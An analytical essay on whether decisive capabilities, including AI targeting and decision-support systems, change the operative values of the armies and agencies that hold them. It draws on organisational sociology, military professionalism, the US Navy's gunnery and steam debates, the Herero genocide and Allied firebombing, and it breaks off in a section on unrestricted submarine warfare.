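# How adopting decisive AI capabilities can change the values of the institutions that wield them

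## Institutional values, decisive capabilities and the argument that links them

Governments and the public often decide who may hold a powerful technology by judging the holder's character. A parliament pays for a new weapon because it believes its army's officers respect the law of war. Regulators let a company build advanced AI because the company has promised to put safety before profit and they have some reason to believe the promise. These judgements concern the organisation as it is today. But the organisation will keep the technology for years, and using it will affect whom the organisation hires, what its people do all day and what they come to regard as normal. After ten or twenty years, it may no longer be the institution that people agreed to trust.

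In the first half of the twentieth century, sociologists were already asking how an organisation's methods change its purposes. AI makes this question more pressing, because an AI system can take over part of the judgement about whether to act, as well as the action itself.

### Terms

An institution here is a formal organisation, such as an army, an agency or a company, with roles, rules and decision procedures that outlast its members. Risi (2022), in *Institutional theory-based research on corporate social responsibility*, adopts the management scholars Kraatz and Flores's definition of values as "beliefs about the things that are worth having, doing, and being". Because an organisation does not hold beliefs as a person does, it helps to distinguish its professed values from its operative ones. Its professed values are what it claims to stand for in its codes, laws and speeches. Its operative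 values are what it in fact rewards, tolerates and punishes. A police force's professed values are on its website, but learning its operative values requires finding out whom it promotes, which complaints it drops and which acts end a career. Members also share a self-conception, an idea of what their institution is and what a good member does.

A decisive capability is a means of action so superior that its holder can usually prevail in a given contest whatever the opponent does. A modern air force has one against a militia without air defences, but not against another modern air force. This is a much weaker notion than the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", which is enough superiority to dominate the entire world. According to an entry on the EA Forum (2020), a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, even that advantage depends on the holder's situation,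 since a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Nobody has dominated the whole world, so all the historical evidence about what superiority does to its holders comes from narrower contests.

Delegation means giving an AI system a judgement or action that used to be left to a person. It comes in degrees. A decision-support system only recommends or ranks options, and a person formally decides. But if that person accepts nearly every recommendation, much of the judgement has still moved to the software.

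### How an organisation can have values of its own

An army might have values over and above those of its soldiers, though the idea may seem odd. The philosopher Peter French argued in the 1980s that a corporation can have intentions of its own because it has an internal structure for making decisions, with set positions and levels of authority. Philip Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) makes a related point with a voting puzzle. Three employees who own a company together must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that they should do so if the danger is serious, the protection is effective and each of them can bear the loss. Employee A doubts that the protection would work, B thinks the danger is slight, and C finds the loss too heavy. Each accepts the other two conditions but votes against giving up the pay rise because one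 is missing.

Each consideration gets two of the three votes, but all three employees oppose the sacrifice. If the chair takes a vote on each consideration and derives the decision from the results, the company gives up the pay rise and so adopts a view that all its members reject.

Pettit argues that a group which has to give reasons for what it does cannot keep voting directly on conclusions, as the employees could. Its judgements accumulate, and eventually the answer to a new question follows from earlier ones. Members must then either accept that answer or vote afresh and risk contradicting the group's earlier judgements. Many groups with a purpose accept it. Something similar plausibly holds for values, since new recruits inherit precedents, rules and promotion criteria that they did not choose and might have voted against. Similarly, people continue to blame a state for an unjust war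 after the ministers who started it have retired.

Not everyone accepts that groups are agents in this sense. *Accounting for groups*, a study of how a powerful international regulatory board reaches its judgements, found that the board violated each of the conditions in the formal argument that Pettit developed with Christian List, and that the behaviour of individuals readily explained the violations. What looks like a group with a mind may just be individuals deliberating together. The worry about decisive capabilities is compatible with either view, because it requires only that what an organisation rewards and punishes can stay the same while its members come and go, and can change while most of them stay.

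### How means turn into ends

Philip Selznick, an American sociologist of the mid-twentieth century, distinguished the bare organisation, which he described as "an expendable tool", from the institution, which people value for its own sake. He wrote that to institutionalise is "to infuse with value beyond the technical requirements of the task at hand" (quoted in Scott, 1987, *The Adolescence of Institutional Theory*). His "institution" is narrower than the one defined above, which includes new organisations that nobody is yet attached to. People will defend an institution, including its habits, rather than replace it as they would a tool when a better one comes along.

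Selznick's best-known case was the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that the US Congress chartered in 1933 to build electric power and navigation works in a poor river basin in the South. As Besharov and Khurana (2012) recount in *Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands*, the Authority chose to run its farm programme with local agencies, which looked like an administrative decision. The decision won it powerful allies, whose support kept it alive while it built up its electricity business. It also led the Authority to defend the interests of relatively prosperous farmers and to oppose conservation policies it had originally set out to promote.

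Besharov and Khurana also describe a study by Kraatz and colleagues of American liberal arts colleges that adopted "enrolment management". The colleges merged their admissions and financial aid offices and began to award aid with enrolment and revenue targets in mind. The reorganisation seemed innocuous, but the aid officers, who had traditionally protected the colleges' commitment to equal access, lost their independence, and the colleges took on market values along with the targets. This closely resembles the worry about AI, since the colleges adopted a technique and their values changed with it. It is weaker evidence that the technique caused the change, because a college that already cares more about money than it used to is presumably also the most likely to adopt such a system.

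In *Social Theory and Social Structure*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1957) explained how a means can become an end, a process known as goal displacement. A bureaucracy needs reliable conduct, so it trains its officials to feel strongly about following rules, and more strongly than the work requires, as a margin of safety. Officials then become attached to the rules themselves rather than to their purpose. When a case arises that the rule-makers did not foresee, officials follow the rule even though this defeats its purpose. Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. The US authorities refused Balchen citizenship because the expedition had interrupted the required five years of continuous residence, although he had sailed on a ship under the American flag.

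Goal displacement can protect restraint. An officer who treats a rule against bombing near hospitals as sacred will keep it even when it is inconvenient. Goal displacement does harm when people value using the tool for its own sake, as when a unit counts sorties flown or targets struck and forgets what they were for. Merton's earlier essay *Social Structure and Anomie* describes an opposite extreme, in which a group stresses a goal so heavily that it permits any method that works, and only technical obstacles hold its members back. An institution near that extreme can look restrained for decades because it lacks the means to behave otherwise, and a decisive capability gives it those means.

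### Value change and its look-alikes

A change in conduct alone is poor evidence of a change in values. An army with more accurate weapons may start striking targets in towns that it used to leave alone, though its concern for civilians is the same, because a strike that would once have killed dozens now kills few. A new chief of staff can order harsher methods, and a successor can withdraw the order, without much change in the officer corps. Some institutions also never lived by the values they professed. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argued that organisations adopt formal rules because society expects them to, and that their daily work may not follow those rules. If an institution's practice already departed from its code, the new capability has exposed its values rather than changed them.

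A hypothetical army has a code that obliges officers to call off a strike when they doubt the target. Its promotion boards honour the code, so officers who call off strikes rise as fast as anyone else. The army then adopts an AI system that proposes targets far faster than its staff could. The number of targets a unit handles becomes easy to count, and the boards begin to use that count in promotions. Nobody rewrites the code, and cadets still learn it by heart, but after ten years most of the colonels are officers who had high counts as captains.

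A rise in strikes in the first year is weak evidence of changed values, since the officers may simply be finding more real targets. Taking the system away would be a better test. If the boards kept passing over cautious officers, the army's operative values had changed, but if they went back to judging officers as they used to, it had only been responding to circumstances. A new chief of staff could not quickly reverse a change in values by order, because colonels who owe their rank to the count now sit on the boards. Hypocrisy is also a poor description, because the boards really did once reward doubt and the colonels may be sincere. Perhaps they have come to understand "doubt" as a confidence score below a certain number. In that case the army's self-conception has changed along with its promotions, and the code has a new meaning although its wording is the same.

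In practice, armies seldom give up systems they have adopted, so researchers have to make do with promotion records, disciplinary files and comparisons with similar units that never had the technology.

### The argument in five premises

The case for concern draws on several bodies of research that mostly do not cite one another. The argument below is a reconstruction, and the people quoted above are not responsible for it.

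1. People trust an institution with a decisive capability because of the values it holds now.
2. Those values rest on four supports: who belongs to the institution, what its members practise, what limits them, and whom they answer to.
3. Holding and using a decisive capability alters these supports.
4. The alteration tends to move operative values away from restraint. (Restraint means not using force or power that one has, because of law, morality or professional code.)
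5. Nobody notices the change, or nobody reverses it, in time to prevent serious harm.

If all five premises hold, an institution's present values are a weak guide to how it will use the capability later. The argument is demanding because it needs every premise. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give all five together about a 33% chance, which is still high if the capability is dangerous enough.

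Trust does not always rest on values. A government may grant a capability subject to inspection and keep the power to take it back, and if most holders worked under such terms, premise 1 would be false of them. People also make a comparative case for trust, arguing that this institution may get worse but that a rival, which is already worse, would otherwise have the capability. Drift defeats that case only if it would make the institution as bad as the rival, so the extent of the drift matters as well as whether it happens.

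Research on civil services gives some support to premise 2. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, describe public servants who differ in their moral outlook, use discretion, face penalties they care about and answer through a chain of superiors to elected politicians. These are civilian versions of the four supports. The differences in outlook matter because colleagues correct one another, and some question instructions or blow the whistle. Evidence against the premise would be an institution that lost one or more of these supports, for example because most of its staff were replaced or outside oversight ended, and still rewarded and punished the same things for decades.

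Premise 3 would fail for an institution that, years after adopting the capability, still recruited the same sort of people, trained them in the same skills, kept them under the same limits and reported to the same overseers. Schmitz and Bryson think that whether an institution changes in these ways is partly a matter of choice. They warn that AI could reduce the variety among officials, but they deny that it must create "ethics sinks", places in an organisation where responsibility is lost. They blame such sinks on bad design of both the technology and the institution. If they are right, premise 3 describes a common but avoidable failure.

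An institution's values may also start to change before the capability is deployed. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) criticised the idea that a team with safe and very capable AI should use it to shut down every other such project by force. Critch claims that the plan harms the institutions that endorse it, and that a project built around it would spread fear among other laboratories well before anyone acted. One critic replied that the essay never shows these problems to be harder than getting the major governments to act jointly. That is a fair point about strategy, but it doesn't address the claim about institutions, which needs evidence of its own. If Critch is right, a study that begins at deployment will miss part of the effect.

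Premise 4 has the least theoretical support. Selznick and Merton explain why values change, but neither gives a reason to expect a change towards more use of force. Selznick even thought that technical competence and formal structure could preserve an institution's values. The opposite effect is also plausible, because an army that is sure of winning can wait, warn civilians and take prisoners in situations where a frightened army could not. It would count against the premise if institutions had tightened their own rules after gaining a decisive capability, and kept them tight even when that put them at a disadvantage. These would have to be cases where the institution could have used more force and chose not to, since an army that never had the means to destroy a city does not show restraint by leaving cities standing.

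Premise 5 concerns whether institutions correct their drift in time. Merton thought that members of a bureaucracy seldom fully see what has gone wrong unless they have detached themselves from the meaning the rules have for them, which suggests that insiders will often be the last to notice. Yet institutions do hold inquiries and rewrite their procedures, although delegating to machines may weaken their ability to learn in this way. Outsiders can also force a correction while the institution needs their money, labour or consent, so a capability that ended this dependence would make premise 5 much more plausible. The best evidence against the premise would be institutions that noticed and corrected their own drift while they still held the capability and before the damage became irreparable.

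## How military professionalism holds values in place

Armies are the best-studied test of premise 2, the claim that four supports hold an institution's values in place. For about seventy years, sociologists have asked why officers with enough force to seize the state mostly don't. The usual answer is that officers belong to a profession, meaning an occupation like medicine or law whose members master a body of knowledge over many years, use it for society's benefit, and largely train, admit and discipline one another. Walker notes in *Character in the British Army* that the military is an odd profession because society authorises soldiers to use abhorrent methods and expects them to do so in a morally appropriate way.

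### Huntington, Janowitz and Moskos

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the classic account, the American political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that three things mark officers as professionals: expertise, responsibility and corporateness. Expertise is skill in the "management of violence", a phrase he borrowed from Harold Lasswell. Officers direct a force that fights, and need not be good shots themselves. Responsibility means that they may use this skill only for purposes society approves, much as a surgeon may cut only to heal. Corporateness is their sense of forming one body, with its own schools, ranks and standards. It does much to hold values in place, because officers are unlikely to commit an act despised by people they have spent twenty years among and whose good opinion they need for promotion.

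Huntington drew from this a policy he called objective civilian control, in which politicians decide which wars to fight and why but leave military matters to officers, who stay out of politics. He contrasted it with subjective control, in which a party or social class makes the army share its outlook. In his view, values weaken when objective control breaks down, for instance when politicians promote officers for party loyalty or officers take up political causes. His account also assumes that officers themselves have the decisive skill. If only a contractor's engineers understand how a targeting system works, part of the army's expertise belongs to people who never held a commission and whom the officer corps cannot discipline.

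The sociologist Morris Janowitz doubted officers could or should live so far apart from civilians. *The Professional Soldier* (1960) contrasts the heroic leader, who continues the warrior's tradition of courage and personal command, with the military manager, who runs a large technical organisation and treats war as a problem of means and costs. Managers became more prominent as weapons grew more complex. Janowitz thought an army needed both types. He also thought nuclear weapons had made total victory a senseless aim, so he wanted armies to become constabulary forces, which are always ready to act, use as little force as they can, and seek stable international relations instead of victory.

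The values of a constabulary force depend on officers who understand politics and keep their ties with civilian life, and on civilians who supervise them closely. Isolation would weaken these values, because officers who meet only one another can easily go back to measuring success by victory. The values might also weaken if managers completely displaced heroic leaders, because a manager can make any operation efficient, including one that a heroic leader would refuse as dishonourable.

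Charles Moskos, also a sociologist, contrasted the army as an institution with the army as an occupation in the 1970s, when the United States had just ended conscription and its army had to compete for recruits in the labour market. He used "institution" in a narrow sense, to mean a calling whose members put the common purpose first and receive esteem, housing and comradeship as well as wages. People in an occupation hold a job under a contract and compare their pay with that of civilians who do similar work. Soldiers who follow a calling need much less supervision because they would feel shame before their comrades if they fell short, while a contract covers only what somebody thought to write down. Market pay weakens the calling, and so can technical specialisation, because a radar technician may look to civilian technicians for standards and for the next job.

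Arthur, Walker and Thoma (2018) point out in *Soldiers of Character* that Moskos believed both tendencies exist in the same army. Some of the junior British officers they interviewed complained about colleagues who saw the army as more of a job than a vocation.

Huntington argues that separation from civilian life protects officers' values, while Janowitz argues that it endangers them. Both may be right, but about different armies, because officers who are left alone tend to keep whatever values they already have.

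### How weapons reach the self-conception of a profession

None of these accounts explains much about what happens when the weapons change. The historian Elting Morison (1950) studied a small, well-documented case, the arrival of continuous-aim gunfire in the US Navy. Guns are hard to aim at sea because the ship rolls. Before 1898, a gun pointer set the barrel at the right height for the range, waited until the roll brought the sights onto the target, and fired slightly early to allow for his own reaction time. On a rough day in 1898, the British captain Percy Scott noticed that one of his pointers was shooting better than the rest. The man was unconsciously turning his elevating wheel back and forth to follow the target. Scott changed the gears on all his guns so that every pointer could do the same, and remounted the telescopic sights so that they no longer recoiled into the pointer's eye.

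In 1899 five American ships each fired for five minutes at an old hulk 1,600 yards away and hit it twice in total. Six years later one naval gunner, using the new method, hit a target at the same range fifteen times in one minute.

William Sims, a junior American officer, learned the method from Scott in 1900 and sent thirteen reports on it to Washington. At first, officials filed the reports without answering. When Sims sent copies to other officers, the Bureau of Ordnance replied that continuous aim was impossible. It had tested the gears on solid ground, where a gun's inertia doesn't help the gunner as it does on a rolling ship. Officials then called Sims an egotist and a falsifier of evidence. He finally wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, who brought him home in 1902 and put him in charge of target practice.

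Morison grants that the resistance had ordinary causes. Sims was a lieutenant 8,000 miles away, criticising equipment his readers had designed, and the navy had just won a war with the old gunnery, although only 121 of its 9,500 shots had hit. But he thinks another cause mattered most: "Military organizations are societies built around and upon the prevailing weapon systems". The officers sensed that a new way of shooting would rearrange their society, and it did. The pointer, once "an individual artist", became a trained technician. Gunnery officers, whom their shipmates had taken lightly, became some of the most powerful people on board, and promotion lists soon reflected this.

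This is good evidence for premise 3. Within a few years, better gunnery changed two of the four supports: what sailors practised and who rose through the ranks. It is no evidence for premise 4, because shooting more accurately is not the same as becoming less restrained.

Morison's other case is the Wampanoag, a steam cruiser that the navy's chief engineer, Benjamin Isherwood, designed during the Civil War to hunt British merchant ships. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Wampanoag I (ScFr)* describes an unusually long, narrow hull and a novel geared engine. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, she averaged 16.6 knots for 38 hours in her 1868 trials and reached 17.75, about three knots more than any ship had managed at sea. The officers who ran the trials thought no seagoing screw steamer could match her for speed or economy. A year later, a board under Admiral Goldsborough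 found that her engine was powerful but uneconomical, inefficient and unsuitable for a warship. The navy removed four of her eight boilers and hardly used her again.

In *Men, Machines, and Modern Times* (1966), Morison stressed that the board also worried about character, fearing that sailors who tended engines would not develop the boldness and skill that work under sail demanded. This worry had some basis. *America's technological sailor*, a dissertation on the US Navy from 1812 to 1912, concludes that steam radically changed the sailor's profession, which lost part of its old relationship with the ship and the ocean. The board's worry is also an early version of the present concern with moral deskilling, the loss of moral judgement through lack of practice.

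It is hard to say whether the board was guarding values or privilege, because the officers' standing came from the same skills that they believed formed character. In their defence, the Naval Institute's article notes that coal was expensive and that the navy had no coaling stations in the Far East, where American trade most needed protection. It also finds animosity towards Isherwood, who had overridden other officers' advice on the hull. The board's report recommended "consulting, instead of ignoring, experienced naval minds". Engineers had long had an awkward place among naval officers. American Heritage's *Inventing a Modern Navy* (2025) recounts that when the navy's first engineer went to sea in the 1830s, nobody knew where he belonged, and the officers let him dine with them partly because his father had been in the British diplomatic service.

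The historian William McBride found the same thing over a longer period. According to FitzSimonds's (2002) review of his book, *Technological Change and the United States Navy, 1865–1945*, McBride argues that senior naval leaders generally resisted technologies that threatened the current capital ship and would have moved power to people with other skills.

The board wanted to turn the Wampanoag into a better sailing vessel. Had it cared mainly about character, it could have kept the fast ship for war and trained sailors on sailing ships, as several navies still do. Money and rank probably explain most of the decision, and the concern for character may have been sincere, but it was also convenient. So when officers object that a new technology threatens their profession's values, the objection alone is weak evidence that those values are their main concern. It is stronger evidence when they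 propose another way to preserve the value and would accept the technology on that condition.

### What happens to British officers after Sandhurst

Huntington and Janowitz relied mostly on history and on what officers told them. Arthur and colleagues tried to measure whether officers apply their army's professed values. They gave four written dilemmas to 242 people at three career stages: cadets at Sandhurst (the British Army's officer academy), lieutenants and captains with up to five years' service, and captains and majors with six to ten.

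In one dilemma, an officer delivering supplies comes across an injured Somali man in the middle of a volatile crowd. In another, a sergeant major presses for information about two captured soldiers, and aggressive methods might produce it. The remaining dilemmas concern whether to tell investigators about soldiers' unauthorised tactics, and what to do about a friend's forbidden relationship with a female soldier. Participants rated possible actions and reasons, then picked the best and the worst. Their scores measured how closely they agreed with panels of serving officers and other military experts.

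Average agreement was 65%. Cadets scored 68%, lieutenants 65%, captains 63% and majors 67%, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance. A statistically significant pattern appeared only when the researchers separated the infantry and artillery from the other branches. On the dilemma about captured soldiers, infantry and artillery cadets scored 82%, officers in their first years after Sandhurst 70%, and the more senior group 75%. In the other branches, scores rose from 71% to 73% and then 80%. On the dilemma about the injured Somali, infantry and artillery scores also dipped, from 56% to 46%, then partly recovered to 50%. Arthur and colleagues think that early service in the infantry and artillery leads officers to favour completing the mission at the expense of other considerations.

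This fits premise 2, because it suggests that daily practice in a regiment can work against what an academy has taught. But the evidence is thin. Only 23 of the cadets were bound for the infantry or artillery, and the researchers compared different people at each stage, so they did not observe anyone change. Cadets are also used to being tested and may simply be better at giving the expected answer. The number of operational tours made no significant difference to scores, which counts against the simplest explanation, that combat erodes values. In *Special Operations Command*, a review of ethics and leadership in Australia's special forces, Whetham (2020) cites the study as showing that officers' alignment with army values declines after the cadet stage and only partly recovers, which is a stronger claim than the overall figures support.

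A more recent internal review, the Centre for Army Leadership's *Values, a contextual review*, found that British soldiers understand the army's values and recognise their importance, whatever their rank or regiment. The two findings are compatible. An officer can know that "respect for others" is an army value and still drive past the injured man because the supplies are late.

### When the profession itself drives the violence

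A sceptic can object that professional codes mainly serve the profession. A code wins officers public trust and the right to discipline fellow officers, and it restricts them little if they enforce it loosely. The content of the codes partly supports this objection. Arthur and colleagues cite Paul Robinson's survey of twelve lists of military values from eight countries, in which loyalty, courage, self-sacrifice and discipline were prominent. All four make an army fight better. Robinson complained that many ethics training programmes ignore another purpose of military ethics, which is to limit force and protect other people from soldiers' power.

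Codes have also failed to prevent atrocities. Whetham examined why Australian special forces soldiers apparently murdered prisoners and civilians in the years before 2014. He found no suggestion that anyone, including the perpetrators, had thought the killings were legal. The officers had received most of the ethics education, but they were physically and culturally remote from the places where they could have influenced events.

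A lack of professionalism might explain these failures, but it is harder to blame in the case of the German army, which other armies copied. Huntington dated the birth of the military profession to a Prussian decree of 1808 and admired the standards of the German officer corps. In *Absolute Destruction* (2005), the historian Isabel Hull argues that the corps' own professional culture pushed it towards extremes. It prized the battle of annihilation, a quick and total victory over the enemy's forces. It trained officers to act boldly on their own initiative, and when an operation failed, they tended to conclude that they had used too little force.

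In 1904 the Herero people rose against German rule in South West Africa, now Namibia. General Lothar von Trotha planned to encircle and destroy their fighters at the Waterberg in August, but most of the Herero broke out towards the desert. His troops pursued them, and many men, women and children died of thirst. In October Trotha proclaimed that his soldiers would shoot every Herero man found within German territory and drive out the women and children. Hull argues that the pursuit had become an extermination before the proclamation, because officers who had failed to win the decisive battle kept applying the methods they knew. Berlin withdrew the order in December, but thousands of prisoners then died in camps.

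Historians such as Jürgen Zimmerer give colonial racism a larger role in these events. Hull does not deny the racism, but she finds the same habits in Europe during the First World War, when the German army deported civilians from occupied Belgium and France for forced labour and devastated land as it retreated. She also compares Germany with Britain, whose army held Boer families in camps where many thousands died. After campaigners and members of Parliament protested, civilians took over the camps and the death rate fell. The German constitution, by contrast, placed the army under the Kaiser's personal command, beyond the control of parliament and largely of the chancellor, so few people outside the army could stop such conduct.

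The German officers had ample expertise and corporateness, and they believed they were meeting their responsibility, which they understood as serving their country. Professionalism seems to hold an institution's values in place whether or not those values include restraint. This supports Janowitz's view that civilians need to supervise how an army fights as well as decide whom it fights. Modern rifles and artillery gave the German army a great advantage over the Herero, but the case does not show that this decisive capability corrupted it. Hull traces the army's habits to earlier lessons, above all from the war with France in 1870 and 1871.

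### Will the profession shape AI?

Officers are now having this argument about themselves. The British Army (2026) describes its values as guiding principles that "remain constant" while conflict grows more complex. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an article published by the Australian Army's research centre, argues that the army's values endure but must also evolve, and that the profession must shape AI rather than be shaped by it. It builds on the work of Simon Stuart, Australia's Chief of Army, who has said the profession rests on jurisdiction (its unique task of applying land power for the nation), expertise and self-regulation.

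Its concrete proposals include that armies should train specialist "AI officers", hold exercises with the AI switched off, and write into doctrine that commanders must be able to explain, challenge and override what a system recommends. Australian gunners already work in a similar way. They let a computer calculate firing data because it is faster, but somebody must check the result by hand against maps and safety limits before the guns fire. The gunners have fitted the computer into their own practice, and their commander is still responsible for the shot.

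The article also discusses the worry, already familiar from drone crews, that remote and automated warfare will weaken soldiers' sense of service and sacrifice. It argues that courage can take new forms, such as challenging an AI recommendation under pressure. That would be a welcome change in how the army sees itself, but "courage" could just as easily come to mean trusting the system and acting before the enemy does.

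Morison's history suggests a difficulty with leaving the limits on military AI to the profession. After 1902 the US Navy wrote the drills and ran the tests for its new gunnery, and within a few years the gunnery had changed whom the navy promoted. The AI officers whom the Australian article proposes could rise in the same way, and they would then help write the rules for the systems that made their careers. Alfred Thayer Mahan, the naval strategist, held that no military service should or can reform itself, and Morison read Sims's appeal to Roosevelt as confirmation. The Australian article accepts civilian control, but it argues that the profession should lead on these limits without waiting for policymakers, and it relies heavily on internal ethics boards.

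Its case would be stronger if such rules survived when following them became a disadvantage in combat. The gunners' manual check takes time, and an enemy who skips it may fire first. If gunners still make the check in a war where they lose engagements because of it, the profession will have shaped the machine in at least one respect.

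## Bombing, gas and nuclear weapons: when decisive weapons loosen or tighten restraint

The US Army Air Forces entered the Second World War with a rule that their bombers should hit factories and other military targets in daylight and leave residential districts alone. The rule soon became a disadvantage in combat, and by March 1945 the bombers were setting fire to one of the most crowded parts of Tokyo. This is the best-known case supporting premise 4, that a decisive capability tends to move an institution's values away from restraint. But the United States, Britain and Germany did not use gas against one another's troops during the war, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945.

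### From Roosevelt's appeal to the Tokyo raid

On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, President Franklin Roosevelt asked the European powers to promise not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities. In his message, sent to London in the telegram *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he called such bombing "inhuman barbarism", but he asked each government to hold back only if its opponents did. That December, in his *Statement Discouraging the Sale of Airplanes to Belligerents Who Bomb Civilians* (1939), he urged American manufacturers to keep the matter in mind before selling aircraft abroad. In 1940 General Henry Arnold, the head of the air force, likewise rejected fire attacks on cities as "contrary to our national policy of attacking only military objectives" (quoted in Ralph, *Improvised Destruction*, 2006).

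The air force's own reasons were less humane than this suggests. Instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School taught that a modern economy was so interconnected that it would collapse if bombers destroyed a few critical factories. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *When Pop History Bombs* points out that they favoured precision because they thought it most effective, and that they expected hardship to turn civilians against their leaders. Restraint adopted for its effectiveness is hard to sustain once the method stops working. Some leaders were ready to abandon restraint even before then. In November 1941 George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, secretly told reporters that in a war with Japan American bombers would set fire to its "paper cities" without hesitating over civilians.

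In Europe the method worked badly. The British had found in 1941 that most of their night bombers missed by miles, and from February 1942 they aimed at whole cities. The Americans refused to join them, but Germany was cloudy, and in November 1943 Arnold approved bombing through the clouds by radar. *It Made a Lot of Sense to Kill Skilled Workers* (Searle 2002) reports that only about 4% of the bombs aimed this way fell within a mile of the aiming point. In the last eighteen months of the European war, American bombers flew at least 69 large raids on targets listed in their own records as city areas. They also dropped many incendiaries on rail yards, which hardly burn but were usually in the middle of towns. The official policy of precision never changed, but commanders reasoned that radar bombing was better than no bombing.

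*The Rise of American Air Power* (Sherry, 1987) recounts that by the end of the war, British crews using visual markers often bombed more accurately at night than Americans did by radar in daytime. Their commander, Arthur Harris, still kept aiming at cities. The British had originally adopted area bombing because their accuracy was poor, so their continued use of it after accuracy improved is hard to explain as a mere response to circumstances. Sherry puts German civilian deaths from British and American bombing at between 300,000 and 600,000.

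The written plans for Japan went further. In May 1943 the American Air Staff asked for a study of how well Japanese cities would burn, and the October study listed casualties among workers as one of the intended effects. The Joint Chiefs of Staff approved urban industrial areas as targets in April 1944. Planners justified this on the grounds that small workshops in Japanese homes supplied the arms factories. That September an officer on Arnold's target committee said the members were "intrigued" by the prospect of chaos in six cities and 584,000 deaths. They expected the attacks to cut Japan's output by about 15%. The committee wanted to burn the six cities within a few weeks, ideally in March 1945, as a break from precision bombing.

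The aircraft for the job was the B-29, which had cost about three billion dollars to develop, about 50% more than the atomic bomb. Arnold hoped it would win the air force its independence from the army. In late November 1944, 111 B-29s set out from the Mariana Islands to destroy an aircraft engine plant near Tokyo. Only 24 bombed the plant, and they damaged 1% of it. Cloud and violent winds at high altitude spoiled one raid after another.

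Arnold feared that the army and navy would take his bombers, and he wanted results he could show them. According to Ralph, Arnold came to judge the campaign by tonnage dropped, sorties flown and photographs of damage. These measures favoured area bombing, because it is hard to tell how losing one factory affects an economy. Haywood Hansell, who commanded the B-29s in the Marianas, later wrote that "photographs of burned-out cities also speak for themselves". In December Washington asked Hansell for a trial fire raid on Nagoya. He protested but carried it out on 3 January, and a few days later he learned that Curtis LeMay would replace him.

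LeMay's precision raids did no better. On 17 February navy aircraft badly damaged the engine plant that the B-29s had kept missing, and the newspapers praised the navy. On the night of 9 March LeMay sent more than 300 B-29s over Tokyo at low altitude, carrying incendiaries but no ammunition for their guns. The air force's official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, puts the target area's average population density at 103,000 people per square mile. The fire burned nearly sixteen square miles and left a million people homeless. Tokyo's police counted 83,793 dead. Searle thinks this is almost certainly too low, and Ralph puts the figure at roughly 100,000.

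The list of six cities grew to 67. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had been promised by his assistant secretary that there would be only precision bombing in Japan. He asked Arnold about this promise on 1 June, nearly three months after the Tokyo raid, and then put only Kyoto off limits. The government's postwar Strategic Bombing Survey contains estimates of the Japanese killed from the air, including by the two atomic bombs, that range from about 268,000 to 900,000.

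### Explaining the escalation

Searle doubts that the change of commander mattered much. Hansell had already ordered a night fire raid on Tokyo in November, and two of his first nine missions against Japan were area raids, compared with two of LeMay's first eight from the Marianas. LeMay also outranked Hansell and got better results. Ralph replies that no earlier plan called for burning 67 cities, and that Arnold's eagerness for results and LeMay's willingness to gamble explain the scale of the bombing.

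Both are probably right. Planners had accepted killing civilians by October 1943, before any B-29 had dropped a bomb, so using the weapon cannot have caused that acceptance, though the prospect of having it may have helped. The limit of six cities and a few weeks disappeared only after the Tokyo raid succeeded.

Sherry attributes this to what he calls technological fanaticism, "a pursuit of destructive ends expressed, sanctioned, and disguised" by the organisation and use of technology. He admits that "fanaticism" is a strange word for such calm men. But they had no clear account of how burning cities would make Japan surrender, so they worked on what they could improve and count, such as bomb loads, radar training and square miles burned. This is Merton's goal displacement on an enormous scale. Words like "dehousing" obscured the deaths, and in a long chain of command each man could feel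 that someone else, or the technology itself, had made the decision.

Searle's documents are evidence against part of this. The planners disguised very little, since they wrote openly that killing and injuring workers would reduce production, and destruction with that aim is not an end in itself. But the record favours Sherry on whether the aim really governed the campaign, because if it had, it should also have been able to stop the campaign. By June 1945 the directors of the Strategic Bombing Survey were urging Arnold to attack transport instead, and his own target analysts had come to regard the home workshops as useless targets. He still went ahead with LeMay's plan to burn 25 smaller cities. In late July a new directive moved cities down to fourth priority, but it had almost no effect on what the bombers attacked.

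Other explanations for the firebombing involve factors outside the air force. The United States was demanding unconditional surrender and preparing an invasion, and Arnold believed that firebombing would save American lives. Race mattered too. John Dower's *War Without Mercy* (1986) documents the hatred on both sides, and General Ira Eaker, Arnold's deputy at the end of the war, later said that ninety per cent of Americans "would have killed every Japanese". Pearl Harbor and Japan's treatment of prisoners had fed Americans' hatred.

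These causes help explain why so few Americans objected, but not why B-29s burned residential districts of Hankow in December 1944, since it was a Chinese city under Japanese occupation and China was an ally. Hatred of the Japanese also cannot explain the bombing of Hamburg or Dresden. Sherry, who includes racism among the causes he gives, answers that different motives can lead to similar acts.

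The change outlasted the war. LeMay later commanded the country's nuclear bombers and then the Air Force. When China intervened in Korea in November 1950, General Douglas MacArthur ordered his airmen to destroy nearly every town and village between the front and the Chinese border. States did not agree on a treaty rule against treating a whole city as a single target until 1977. If that counts as the correction at issue in premise 5, it came 32 years after the Second World War ended.

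### The submarine order

Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy gave up its rule against sinking merchant ships without warning. The United States had gone to war with Germany in 1917 largely because German submarines were doing this, and a 1930 treaty required submarines to see a merchant crew to safety before sinking its ship. On the afternoon of 7 December 1941, the Chief of Naval Operations ordered "unrestricted air and submarine warfare" against Japan. The navy had prepared for this decision. Doughty (2016), reviewing Joel Holwitt's history of the order, recounts that naval officers had debated the question months earlier, and that the Naval War College and experienced submariners were in favour.

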